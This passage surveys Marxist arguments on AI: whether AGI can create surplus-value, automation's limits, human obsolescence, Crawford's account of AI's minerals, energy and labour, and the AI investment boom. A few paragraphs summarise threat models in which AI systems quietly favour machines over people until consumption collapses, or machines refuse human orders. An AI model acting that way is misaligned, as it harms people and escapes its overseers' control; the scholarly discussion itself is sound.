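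Whether an AGI could create value depends on its social position. Marx's wage workers are free to sell their labour-power but have little else to live on. An AGI would need things like electricity and computing power. Suppose the law recognised it as a person, nobody owned it, and it had to buy these things on the market. If it had nothing to sell but its labour-power, it would have to work for a wage. An employer who hired it would be spending variable capital, and the AGI could produce surplus-value by creating more value than its upkeep cost.

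For example, an AGI might need £40 a day for electricity and rented servers. If it sells a day's labour-power for £40 and adds £100 to the value of a product, its employer keeps the £60 difference. This exchange doesn't require anyone to be human. If AGIs replaced people throughout the economy on these terms, surplus-value and capitalism would continue.

This conclusion follows if the seller's social position is what matters, but getting an AGI into that position is difficult. A company that owned the AGI would already have the £60 and would gain nothing by setting it free to work for someone else. Nineteenth-century slave owners likewise rarely freed their slaves voluntarily. Governments might grant AGIs legal personality for moral reasons, but the pursuit of profit alone doesn't explain why they would.

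Company law offers another route, since a company is already a legal person. Renaud and Cockshott recall that Marx described capitalists as wearing a mask, like actors in Greek drama, and they argue that a computer could wear it too. Trading programs already make contracts that they calculate will be profitable. But an AI that ran a company and sold its services would not necessarily be a worker. A roofer who repairs a house sells finished work, while an employee in a cotton mill sells the ability to work. An AI that controlled its own servers would be closer to the roofer, or to the mill's owner.

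It is also unclear how to count an AGI's hours of labour. Marx measures value in hours of average labour, but an AGI might run at ten times its usual speed on better chips, or divide one task among 1,000 copies. Kjøsen's argument therefore shows that Marx's definitions do not rule out a value-creating machine, but not how much value the machine would create or how likely it is that anyone would employ one for a wage.

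### Wright and Ross on what makes workers different

Wright defends Marx by asking what people can do that machines cannot, and tests the answer with a thought experiment about a taxi driver hidden in a box. Passengers tell the box where to go and pay by card. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that behaves identically and costs the same as the driver's wage. Passengers notice nothing and the company's profit stays the same, so the robot seems to produce whatever surplus the driver produced.

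Wright considers the usual Marxist replies inadequate. Calling value a social relation between people, for instance, only restates the theory being questioned. The reply that workers can strike also fails, because machines can stop too, and a stoppage shows only that production needs whatever stopped.

Wright's own answer is that the test ends too soon. Suppose Uber switches to robots, Lyft keeps its human drivers, and people start ordering more food from restaurants. Lyft's drivers notice the demand and begin carrying meals between passengers, while Uber's robots keep carrying only passengers. Lyft's profit rises because its drivers found a new way of working. Wright concludes that Marx's theory explains changes in profit rather than its level. People can cause these changes in any industry by working harder or smarter, while each machine has only a limited set of abilities.

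However, Wright recognises that this makes the difference depend on the state of technology. He expects that future machines may also notice market opportunities. They would then become "hybrid capital", able to create surplus-value until their limitations made them obsolete. He thinks people could eventually build machines with all human abilities, but that these equals would probably refuse to take our orders.

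By this standard, some machines already look like hybrid capital. AutoML, for example, works smarter by searching for better ways to build neural networks. But a person chose that problem, whereas Lyft's imaginary drivers spotted an opportunity that nobody had asked them to look for. Wright's argument gives a reason to watch for machines that do this, but no reason to believe they are impossible.

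Ross objects that Wright has misread Marx. Einstein developed special relativity in his spare time while employed at the Swiss patent office, and the theory later transformed industry. Einstein was an enormous source of profit on Wright's account, but Ross argues that Marx would count only his paid work at the office, because Marx's theory concerns what employers get from wage labour, not who has useful ideas. Ross also wonders whether Wright would have to count ChatGPT as a source of value.

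Ross relies on competition rather than inventiveness. Suppose a robot costs £10,000 and makes goods that sell for £15,000 over its lifetime. Other firms will buy the same robot and produce more, and the price of the goods will fall until one robot's output sells for £10,000 and the extra £5,000 disappears. A firm with a monopoly could keep the £5,000, but Ross argues that the firm would only be taking profit from its competitors.

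This argument is largely circular. Firms do not usually invest £10,000 just to get £10,000 back years later, so they would stop buying robots before the price fell that far. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx says that prices tend towards cost plus an average profit. Ross could reply that this average profit ultimately comes from workers elsewhere in the economy, but the dispute is about whether profit must come from workers.

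Ross then imagines a robot that reproduces itself. It works ten hours a day, spends four on its own upkeep and reproduction, and makes a widget in the other six. He argues that competition would push the widget's price to zero, since the robot costs nothing to replace. The widget would be useful, but nobody could sell it at a profit. That would be true if robots were so plentiful that no one wanted another. Until then, the owner could use the six hours to build more robots, so each widget has an opportunity cost. Metal, land and electricity would also remain scarce.

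Ross concludes that machines cannot create surplus-value "no matter how advanced", because they are commodities. That reason does not apply to the AGI in Kjøsen's argument, which nobody buys or sells and which sells its own labour-power as a worker does. Ross and Kjøsen both hold that creating value depends on social position, but they reach different conclusions because Ross considers only machines that somebody owns.

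### What happens as the wage bill approaches zero?

If companies continue to own their AI, the question is whether capitalism can survive without wages. A simple hypothetical economy illustrates the Marxist argument that it cannot. Each worker earns 1 a year in wages and adds 2 in value. Companies have 500 in total capital and keep moving it from wages to machines.

| Workers | Wages (v) | Machines and materials (c) | Surplus-value (s) | Rate of profit | Surplus-value if wages were zero |
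|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| 50 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 490 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As the last column shows, wage cuts cannot prevent this outcome, because fewer workers create less value for employers to keep.

In *Late Capitalism*, written in the early 1970s, Ernest Mandel called full automation "the absolute inner limit of the capitalist mode of production" (quoted in Morris-Suzuki 1984, *Robots and Capitalism*). He believed that capitalism could never automate everything, because doing so would destroy surplus-value, and according to Ross he expected companies to resist automation beyond a certain point. Ross finds this implausible because each company gains an advantage by automating before its rivals, whatever happens to overall profits. He therefore expects automation to continue until it brings capitalism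 down.

Morris-Suzuki accepts the limit but thinks capitalism can operate close to it for a long time. In her "perpetual innovation economy", robots make the goods, while people design new products and write the software. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and helps make 1,000 products, it adds an hour of labour to each. If it helps make a million, it adds less than four seconds to each, and competition soon drives prices down. Companies must therefore keep paying people to develop something new.

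Morris-Suzuki's evidence came from Japan, where the number of robots grew from about 3,000 in 1978 to over 19,000 in 1982 while profit rates stayed between 5% and 6%. Renaud and Cockshott later used Japan to support the opposite view, because its rate of return had since fallen very low. Neither argument isolates the effect of robots from everything else happening in the country. The greater problem for Morris-Suzuki's theory is that AI is now taking over some of the work of innovation. If AI took over all of it, no group of workers would be left to supply the surplus-value in her theory.

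The last row of the table also poses a difficulty for Mandel's side, because it shows the machines as still worth 500 when nobody works. By Marx's rule, a machine is worth the labour time it now takes to replace it. Once robots build robots from ore that other robots have mined, that time is zero, and so is the value of the machines. The rate of profit is then 0/0, which is undefined. Total surplus-value does fall to zero, as Mandel says, but we can no longer use Marx's formula to work out what return companies make.

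Renaud and Cockshott find an answer in a model of economic growth that von Neumann published in English in 1945. The model treats labour as one more product, made from the food and clothing that workers consume, so robots can replace the workers without changing the mathematics. Two invented industries illustrate this. For simplicity, each uses up all its machines in a year.

| Industry | Machines used | Energy used | Output |
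|---|---|---|---|
| Machine makers | 30 | 70 | 120 machines |
| Energy producers | 70 | 30 | 120 units of energy |

The machine makers have to buy 70 units of energy, and the energy producers have to buy 70 machines. If a machine and a unit of energy both sell for £1, each industry spends £100 and earns £120. Both make a profit of 20%, and only equal prices give them the same rate. Together, the two industries use 100 machines and 100 units of energy to produce 120 of each. If companies reinvest everything, the economy grows by 20% a year and reaches 38 times its original size after twenty years. It has prices, trade and profits, but no wages or human customers.

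Renaud and Cockshott call this the reductio ad absurdum of capitalism, and expect the economy to expand until it reaches the physical limits of the Earth. They also describe a version in which the owners spend the whole surplus on luxuries. In the example, companies would turn the extra 20 machines and 20 units of energy into yachts and palaces each year, and the economy would stop growing. In both versions, companies make profits without workers.

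Mandel could object that this is no longer capitalism, because it has no wage labour. That is a reasonable definition, but it makes his limit much less reassuring, because companies might continue to own, trade and accumulate after capitalism in his sense had ended. The arithmetic does not imply that the machines would become common property. Ross accepts that the outcome could be "techno-slavery" and depends on political struggle, although he notes that Marx expected socialism.

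The model shows that such an economy is consistent, but not that one will develop. People own companies, and most owners want to consume something. The model also assumes unlimited raw materials and machines that can do every job. Renaud and Cockshott were cautious about the second assumption. Their laboratory's cloth-folding robot weighed a ton and needed a strengthened floor. In 2016 they saw no serious threat to human work until someone built a universal robot.

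### Obsolescence without a rebellion

Before reaching any such limit, an economy could leave most people with nothing to sell. Marx argued that mechanisation creates a surplus population of workers whom employers do not currently need, but he expected many of them to find other jobs. Liu (2025) explains in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that, in Marx's account, displaced workers become cheap, which gives employers new ways to profit from them. The English economist David Ricardo thought lasting unemployment was more likely.

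Labour can be cheap and still go unused, as happened with horses. Diesel tractors replaced farm horses from the 1920s, and the number of horses fell. People were not replaced in the same way because they could do many other things, which is why Renaud and Cockshott call us "universal robots". An AGI that could do any job would remove this protection. If it did every kind of work for £2 an hour, nobody would have to pay a person more than that for the same result. Some people might still find work at £2, but they could not live on it if food and housing cost them the equivalent of £5 an hour.

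Economists who do not use Marx's theory of value also study the possibility that human labour will become worthless. *What Will Remain for People to Do* defines AGI as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people, and explores which paid work might survive. In *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, Mason reports Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's result that output keeps growing while wages collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do but none for AI. The possibility of worthless labour therefore does not depend on whether Kjøsen, Wright or Ross is right about value.

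*Inhuman Power* goes further and considers a capitalism with no place for people. According to Khreiche, it suggests that AGI might leave humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". This could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Companies would replace workers to cut costs, people would lose their income, and production would shift towards what the remaining buyers want. If those buyers are mostly other companies, they may outbid people for land and energy.

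People can survive without jobs. Children and pensioners live without wages because families and governments support them, and a society with abundant machines could support everyone. The danger depends on who controls the machines and whether anyone can make those people share what the machines produce. Renaud and Cockshott fear that the wealthy would see no point in supporting people they did not need, and recall that the Nazis called people they considered unproductive "useless mouths". Even if everyone survived, a permanent loss of any say over the future would fit the definition of an existential catastrophe.

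Competition might also push production away from human needs against the owners' wishes. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which profit-seeking companies use AI to help produce and promote more AI. In this model, AI systems that favour machines slightly more than efficiency requires when planning a company's production will spread unless companies can detect the waste and stop using them. They find that if AI systems are less than perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome cuts consumption to catastrophic levels. This can happen even if the systems neither hate people nor are aware of them. This is a result about a model, but it supplies a mechanism that Renaud and Cockshott's growing robot economy lacks.

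*Inhuman Power* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known case for existential risk from AI, both assume that general intelligence does not need a human body, that a machine might have it without consciousness, and that such a machine might improve its own design. Bostrom also describes a future in which competition produces a highly advanced economy with nobody left to enjoy it. None of the three shared assumptions comes from Marx, and a reader who doubts that AGI is possible has the same reason to doubt both Kjøsen and Bostrom.

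The book also draws on the British philosopher Nick Land, who treats capitalism and AI as a single process that improves itself through feedback and depends on humans only temporarily. Land celebrates this process and thinks nobody can stop it. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff take seriously his idea that capital could outgrow people, but they want to break capital's hold over technology and consider the outcome still open.

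They differ from Bostrom mainly over where the danger comes from. Bostrom worries most about a powerful system whose makers gave it the wrong goals. On the Marxist account, solving that problem would not remove the danger, because machines that pursued their owners' profits as intended could still make everyone else unnecessary.

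## What does tracing AI's minerals, energy and workers show?

The AI industry depends on a great deal of human labour, as well as on metals, electricity and water. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021), a scholar of technology who has worked in universities and in a company's AI laboratory, traces these supplies to their sources and asks who is harmed. She compares her method to an atlas, which puts close-up maps next to maps of the whole world. She visits a mine, a warehouse, a collection of images and an archive of leaked intelligence documents, and looks for the connections between them.

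She explains the approach with two pictures. A diagram from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero shows only positions on a Go board. A blueprint of the first data centre Google built for itself, in Oregon, shows three buildings of 68,680 square feet each, with gas mains, sewers and high-voltage lines. A 2008 estimate put the centre's electricity use at that of 82,000 homes, and Google's lobbyists had secured cheap power and tax exemptions from local officials. The Go diagram gives no sign that any of this was necessary.

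### From a loudspeaker back to the mine

Crawford first tried the method on a single product, Amazon's Echo, a loudspeaker that answers spoken questions. In *Anatomy of an AI System*, she and Vladan Joler, a professor of art, drew a huge diagram of the Echo's life from ore to electronic waste (Crawford and Joler, 2018). The diagram repeats a triangle adapted from Marx, in which workers use tools and materials to make a product. That product becomes the material for the next triangle, so miners' ore goes to a smelter, and the metal goes to a component maker. An owner takes a profit at each stage.

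A scale of incomes appears beside the triangles. Some cobalt miners in Congo earned about a dollar a day, while Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gained an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. A miner would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos gained in one of those days. This compares a wage with a rise in personal wealth that came mainly from Amazon's share price. It doesn't measure how much of the profit on an Echo came from the mine.

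Even manufacturers struggle to trace these supply chains. Intel had more than 19,000 suppliers and took over four years to make sure its processors contained no tantalum from Congo.

*Atlas of AI* starts at Silver Peak, a Nevada settlement of about 125 people on the edge of an underground lake of lithium brine. A mining company pumps the brine into open ponds and lets the water evaporate. Earlier miners had stripped the area of silver and gold, and the nearby town of Blair, founded in 1906, was almost empty by 1918. Crawford expects Silver Peak to empty out too once the lithium runs out, within forty years on the most hopeful estimate.

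The Silver Peak lithium mine is only loosely connected with AI. Lithium goes into rechargeable batteries, and Crawford and Joler say a phone battery contains under 8 grams and a Tesla's about 7 kilograms. Data centres keep batteries for backup power, but most of Crawford's evidence of rising demand concerns electric cars, and the mine would probably be busy without AI. Crawford's book gives 138 pounds (63 kilograms) for a Tesla, but that figure probably refers to lithium carbonate, which is less than a fifth lithium by weight.

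Mining does damage whichever industry buys the metal. Near Baotou in Inner Mongolia, an artificial lake holds more than 180 million tons of waste from processing ore, including ore for the rare earth elements in hard drives and loudspeakers. Tracing a supply chain shows that AI uses a material, but estimating how much of the damage AI causes also requires knowing its share of the demand.

### Electricity and water

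Crawford's energy figures are now old, and one was misleading from the start. She reports a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that running a single language model released 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. That estimate was for an automated search through many possible designs, not one ordinary training run. Google researchers with access to the company's records later calculated that the actual emissions were about 88 times lower. But companies have since built far larger models, so this correction is little help in estimating the industry's total emissions today.

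The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals include email, video and storage as well as AI. The share is higher in the United States, which has many of the data centres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres there used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023.

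A single AI request uses very little energy and water. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. A million such requests would use 240 kilowatt-hours, roughly what eight American homes use in a day. Google did not count the energy used to train the model or the water that power stations use. It also said that the energy per request had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year.

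Larry Lohmann, a researcher at the British environmental group The Corner House, doubts that such efficiency will reduce total energy use. In the bianet interview *Larry Lohmann*, he cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that using coal more efficiently had led Britain to burn more of it, because coal power became cheaper. If the energy for each request falls by a factor of 33 but people make 50 times as many requests, total use rises by about half. The forecast of rapid growth suggests that Lohmann is right that the total won't fall, at least for this decade.

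Water is mainly a local problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 66 billion litres in 2023. That is a small amount for a whole country, but a single data centre can use a large share of a dry town's water. Crawford describes a National Security Agency (NSA) data centre in drought-prone Utah that was expected to need 1.7 million gallons (6.4 million litres) a day. The agency at first refused to reveal how much the centre actually used, citing national security.

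Secrecy makes it hard to check claims on either side. Lohmann repeats a claim from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, would have used more than 1,000 times as much drinking water as the 88,000 people living there. The figure must be wrong, because even if each resident used only 100 litres a day, the data centre would have needed 8.8 billion litres a day, nearly fifty times as much as all American data centres together. Someone probably confused litres with cubic metres, which differ by a factor of 1,000. If so, the data centre would have needed about as much water as the whole town. That is still a serious demand during a long drought, and local volunteers defeated the project.

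### The people who do the work

Crawford's chapter on labour begins in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. Robots carry shelves weighing up to 3,000 pounds to workers, who pick out the oddly shaped objects that robots cannot handle. Workers may be "off task" for only 15 minutes of a ten-hour shift. Many of the workers she saw wore knee braces or wrist guards, and her guide pointed out vending machines stocked with painkillers. She is more interested in how employers come to treat workers like robots than in whether robots will replace them.

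The central measure is "the rate", the number of items a worker must handle in a given time. When workers in Minnesota organised, Amazon's representatives agreed to discuss almost anything except the rate, because a higher rate lowers the labour cost of each item. At $15 an hour, a worker who packs 100 items an hour costs the company 15 cents an item, and one who packs 120 costs 12.5 cents. In Marx's terms, the company gets more labour out of the same labour-power. Crawford's analysis is closest to *Capital* here, and the software can have this effect without being very intelligent.

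Other workers label training data or remove violent and abusive material. Crawford cites an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks. Many earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated. Reviewing abusive content can also cause lasting psychological harm. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 for each hour. Sama also had to pay for managers and offices, so the difference was not all profit, but only a small share of the money reached the workers.

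Companies now also pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write difficult questions and judge models' answers. Mercor, an American company that recruits them, said in 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. AI is therefore not only a product of very cheap labour. Once a model can do simple tasks, correcting it takes scarcer skills, which cost more. These experts can still be exploited in Marx's sense if they add more value than they receive. They also lack lasting security, because they work on contract and a company can stop hiring them when it no longer needs their help to improve a model.

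### Labels, categories and the state

Companies have treated almost anything they can reach online as training material, including family photographs and newsgroup arguments from the 1990s. Crawford objects that this strips pictures and conversations of their context, as well as harming privacy. She looks most closely at ImageNet, an image dataset whose categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet's creators collected pictures from search engines and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to sort them, at about fifty a minute.

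ImageNet once had 2,832 categories of people. They included "debtor", "boss" and "colour-blind person", which describe things no photograph can show, as well as racist and sexist insults. A picture of a woman lying on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac". In 2019 a project led by the artist Trevor Paglen let people see which of these labels their own photographs would get. ImageNet's creators then removed 1,593 of the categories. Crawford thinks this didn't fix the main mistake, which was to assume that a person's character or identity is visible in a picture.

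Here the hidden work does affect what a system can do. A program trained on those labels could become very good at predicting which people the workers would call debtors, but still be unable to tell who owes money. More computing power would not help, because the photographs don't contain that information.

The chapter on the state uses documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA in 2013. Crawford argues that ways of tracking and scoring people moved from intelligence agencies into police departments and welfare offices. Michigan, for example, used an automated system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. It wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people, and the state seized tax refunds and demanded penalties of four times the amount supposedly owed. The scheme cost Michigan more than it saved. MiDAS harmed people because officials let a bad program make their decisions, and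 people who focus on the dangers of highly capable machines would overlook this kind of harm.

### How Marxist is this account?

Crawford quotes Marx on how machinery turns the worker into its "appendage", but she draws mainly on science and technology studies, law and political philosophy. Her central idea is extraction, which covers taking minerals from the ground, data from users and effort from workers. Marx's theory of value treats these separately.

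Suppose a worker earns £2 for an hour of labelling that adds £6 to the value of a product. The employer gains £4 in surplus-value. A chip factory also gains £4 by dumping its waste in a river instead of treating it. Crawford would call both extraction. In Marx's theory, only the labelling creates surplus-value, while the factory shifts the cost of its waste onto people downstream. Crawford's wider idea includes harm to people whom no AI company employs. But it doesn't explain where profit comes from or show whether its rate is falling, so her evidence neither depends on the labour theory of value nor confirms it.

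The same problem arises with users. Crawford and Joler describe the owner of an Amazon Echo as simultaneously a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product, because the owner's questions help to train the system. Hoang Minh extends this argument to care and everyday communication, which companies capture as data without recognising them as labour. In Marx's strict sense, someone who talks to an Echo at home is not selling labour-power, and Amazon gets useful material for free, as it might from a natural resource.

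Crawford also disagrees with Marx about what to do. Marx hoped that society would take over its machines. Crawford compares "democratising" AI to democratising weapons manufacturing for the sake of peace, and prefers a politics of refusal, such as bans on facial recognition.

Lohmann stays closer to Marx. His draft book chapter, *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (2026), explains AI's demand for energy, water, minerals and unpaid work through the contradiction between living and dead labour. He identifies three features of living labour (animate movement, rhythms and rules) and uses thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, to update the idea of dead labour. He says in the interview that machines need "abstract" energy. Industry cuts off streams, fuels and sunlight from local uses such as cooking and growing crops, and turns them into a single interchangeable supply.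 This adds to Crawford's account by explaining why people who used the land might still oppose a solar farm built for a data centre.

Lohmann is less convincing about what AI can do. The chapter calls it false propaganda to claim that "scaling", or using larger models with more data and computing power, might lead to AGI. In the interview, he says that AI can never replace living labour because capital needs both. But capital's need for workers does not stop a machine from doing their jobs. He also describes AGI as an attempt to replicate billions of years of evolution by applying energy to processors, which he says would eventually absorb all the available energy in the universe. But engineers do not have to repeat evolution, just as AlphaGo Zero did not have to repeat the history of Go. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not physically require vast amounts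 of energy. Scaling may still fail to produce AGI, but the energy argument does not show that it will.

Lohmann had a more useful idea earlier. *The World Ecology of Living Labour* (2023) suggests that living labour takes place in a "space of reasons", where people can justify what they say and do. AI systems can now write justifications, including complete ones such as proofs in Lean. But a model cannot lose its licence or pay damages when its reasons turn out to be bad, so some person or company has to answer for its work, however good that work becomes.

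### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

Crawford's best-known claim is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She means it is not artificial because it is made of natural resources, fuel, labour and infrastructure. But "artificial" usually means made by people, whatever the materials, as with an artificial hip made of metal and plastic. Her evidence refutes the idea of AI as a mind without a body, and it confirms that AI is artificial in the ordinary sense.

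Crawford denies that AI is intelligent partly because it cannot discern anything without extensive training or predefined rules and rewards, but people also need years of upbringing and schooling. She also distrusts the word "intelligence" because people have used ideas about it to justify slavery and eugenics, and she thinks human intelligence is inseparable from bodies and relationships. One can reserve the word for embodied, social beings, which makes AI unintelligent by definition, but that definition does not predict which tasks AI will fail. Crawford also describes the way programs such as AlphaGo find surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale", which is a fair but incomplete account of how they won.

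Dependence on materials and hidden work does not by itself limit performance. An aircraft needs bauxite mines, oil wells and ground crews. From a list of these, we could learn what materials and labour flying requires, who could ground the aircraft and who should pay for the damage, but not how fast it can fly. Crawford's evidence similarly supports claims about the materials and labour AI requires, and about power and responsibility. It also bears on safety, because people could stop a dangerous system by cutting off its electricity, provided they noticed in time and controlled the supply.

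The best reply on Crawford's behalf comes from the story that opens her book. Around 1900 a retired mathematics teacher in Germany, Wilhelm von Osten, taught a horse named Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, tell the time and spell. A commission that included a psychologist, a vet and a circus manager found no trickery. But two investigators, Carl Stumpf and Oskar Pfungst, noticed that Hans usually failed when the questioner stood far away or did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that questioners, mostly without knowing it, changed their posture, breathing and expression as Hans reached the right number of taps, and that Hans stopped at this signal.

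People can badly misjudge a performance when they do not know what makes it possible. Crawford's modern examples include the company x.ai, which advertised a digital assistant called Amy that could "magically schedule meetings", while contract workers, sometimes on 14-hour shifts, checked and rewrote its emails. In such cases, finding the hidden labour should lower our estimate of what the machine can do.

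The timing of help matters. Hans and Amy both received help while they were being tested. Von Osten had also spent two years training Hans, but that would not have counted against the horse if he had then answered questions when nobody present knew the answers. The fair test is to remove the help and see whether the performance continues, as Stumpf and Pfungst did. AlphaGo Zero passes this test because nobody helped it choose its moves during a match.

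Researchers usually tell the story of Hans as a warning to measure a system's abilities carefully. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), Crawford instead blames the way people defined Hans's achievement. Hans could not do arithmetic, but he could read signals that a commission of experts had missed. An AI system might likewise fail at what its testers meant to measure and be very good at something they had not thought to look for, which is a reason to be careful about both overrating and underrating it.

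## Is the AGI investment boom a response to low profits?

AI requires expensive data centres and chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together spent $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $360 billion in 2025, and as of February 2026 they planned to spend $650 billion that year. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, a reprint from the American socialist magazine Monthly Review, compares these plans with those of 21 other large American companies, including carmakers, railways and Walmart, which totalled $180 billion. Many Marxists think investors are putting so much money into AI partly because they cannot find enough profitable uses for it elsewhere.

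Marxists who link the boom to low profits believe that profitability has fallen or stagnated in most of the economy, leaving owners with more capital than they can invest at an acceptable profit. They call this overaccumulation. A carmaker whose factories are already half idle, for instance, has no reason to build another. Queen's University's *The AI bubble isn't new* argues that capital without productive outlets moves either abroad or into speculation.

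Speculation here means buying fictitious capital, Marx's term for claims on future income, such as shares. If investors want a return of 5% a year, they will pay £100 for a share that they expect to bring in £5 a year indefinitely. If they come to expect £10 a year, the price doubles to £200 before the company has earned any more.

AGI completes the argument because its potential return is almost unlimited. A car factory can never earn more than people spend on cars, but a machine that could do most intellectual work might earn a large part of what the world now pays in wages. Suppose an investor sees a 1% chance that a company will build AGI and be worth $50 trillion. That chance is worth $500 billion, so a price of $300 billion looks cheap. If the chance is only 0.1%, it is worth $50 billion and the same price looks far too high. Investors have no track record from which to estimate the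 chance, so they can honestly justify almost any outlay.

### Crisis, surplus and stagnation

Scott Timcke, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, published in July 2026. Timcke calls AI investment a "crisis response" and expects it to make the crisis worse, because AI companies spend heavily on constant capital and employ few people. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, GPT-4 reportedly cost about $100 million by 2023, and projections for later models reached $1 billion. Timcke acknowledges that the evidence fits Marx's theory but doesn't prove it, since the leading AI companies had not published audited accounts.

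Timcke's account of costs is inconsistent. He writes that a trained model can serve extra users at almost no cost, but also that OpenAI was losing money on each request. In the first case, a company can recover its training costs by selling more answers, while in the second, more sales increase its losses, so the industry's prospects depend heavily on which is true.

Timcke also connects AI to the decline of American power, using the work of the sociologist Giovanni Arrighi. Arrighi thought each leading capitalist power first expands production and trade, then moves into finance as rivals catch up. For example, British capital shifted towards the City of London and lending abroad when German and American manufacturers began to compete with British factories. Arrighi regarded such a shift as the "autumn" of a country's dominance. In the United States, finance's share of corporate profits rose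 from 10% in 1980 to 40% in 2006.

AI fits this pattern only in part, because data centres are physical means of production. Timcke recognises this and describes the boom as a mixture of material and financial expansion, but it is then hard to say what kind of boom would count against the diagnosis. China is also hard to fit into the pattern, because it invests heavily in AI without being a declining power. Several Chinese cities, for example, pay 30% to 60% of companies' AI training costs through vouchers. Timcke expects a long period of instability, with neither the United States nor China clearly in charge.

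*The Fetishism of AI* belongs to a different tradition, which began with Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy's *Monopoly Capital* (1966). Baran and Sweezy argued that giant companies avoid price wars and therefore keep the savings from better methods as profit. As the economy's surplus grows, owners struggle to find uses for all of it. Their successors add that finance has become a main outlet and call the result monopoly-finance capital. *The Fetishism of AI* compares the data-centre boom with the American railways, which used credit to expand much faster than their own profits would have allowed. On this account, profits are too large for the available outlets. Record profits would therefore count against Timcke's explanation but not against this one.

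The historian Robert Brenner and the writers Aaron Benanav and Jason Smith emphasise stagnation. Brenner traces it to manufacturing, where German and Japanese firms entered markets that American firms already supplied. Few companies wanted to abandon expensive factories, so excess capacity held down prices and profits. Benanav and Smith, both writing in 2020, concluded that slow growth was causing the shortage of good jobs that others blamed on robots. The stagnation theory explains why companies invest too little, so a sudden investment boom is surprising. It can explain the AI boom only if one adds the claim that the boom is speculative.

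Pasquinelli cites Matthew Cole, who says these authors have replaced technological determinism with economic determinism and neglected class struggle. Cole points out that as manufacturing declined, services remained dynamic and produced new kinds of automation, including AI. He prefers a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over some tasks but also create new ones for people, and raise demand by lowering prices.

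Pasquinelli uses Ernest Mandel's theory of long waves, periods of faster and slower growth that each last for decades. Mandel thought an upswing ends for reasons inside the economy, as profitability falls, but a new one needs a push from outside, such as a war, new markets or a serious defeat for organised workers. Pasquinelli applies this to AI by reading Marx's formula for the rate of profit as a cycle, in which the rate rises as displaced workers move into new jobs and falls again once AI saturates the market.

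The theory does not settle whether today's boom is the last stage of a long slump or the start of an upswing. Pasquinelli follows Mandel in thinking that employers develop new technologies to overcome workers' resistance. That is a weak explanation for a boom centred on the United States, where only about one in ten workers belongs to a union.

### How economists measure the rate of profit

Marx's formula needs figures for surplus-value, which governments do not publish. Economists usually divide profits by the value of buildings and equipment instead, and they disagree about how. If a firm earns £20 on machines that cost £100 and would now cost £80 to replace, its rate of profit is 20% at the original price and 25% at the current one. Some economists count wages as part of the capital. Some leave out banking, property and government, on the Marxist view that these sectors redistribute surplus-value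 rather than create it. Others distrust the official valuations of equipment, and Jefferies's *The enterprise rate of profit in key US sectors 1994–2020* uses company tax data.

These choices greatly affect the level of the measured profit rate. Dyrehaugen's *Profit-rate*, a set of online notes, quotes an American series by the Marxist economist Michael Roberts in which the rate was 17.5% in 2006 and 16.3% in 2021. Roberts also cites another series, which averages 8.6% for 2001–2020.

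Calculating a world rate of profit also requires choosing how to combine countries. *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (Basu, Huato and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right method is to add up all the profits and divide by all the capital, which weights each country by its share of the world's capital. For example, if one country has capital of 900, output of 300 and profits of 90, and another has capital of 100, output of 200 and profits of 20, their rates are 10% and 20%, and together they earn 110 on 1,000, or 11%. Weighting the two rates by output wrongly gives 14%. Basu and colleagues found this mistake in earlier work by Roberts and by Esteban Maito. In *Measuring a world rate of profit again*, Roberts says that his newest calculations add up the national totals. The same article describes Pooyah Karambakhsh's *Measuring the World Rate of Profit* (2026), which tries four definitions.

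| Series | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Up to about 170 countries, 1960–2019 | Steep fall to 1980, weak downward trend afterwards |
| Karambakhsh | 32 countries, 1952–2019 | 11% in 1966, 7% in 2019 |
| Roberts's American series | United States, 1945–2021 | 23.2% in 1965, 13.5% in 1982, 17.5% in 2006, 16.3% in 2021 |

Basu and colleagues also split the rate of profit into two parts:

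profit / capital = (profit / output) × (output / capital)

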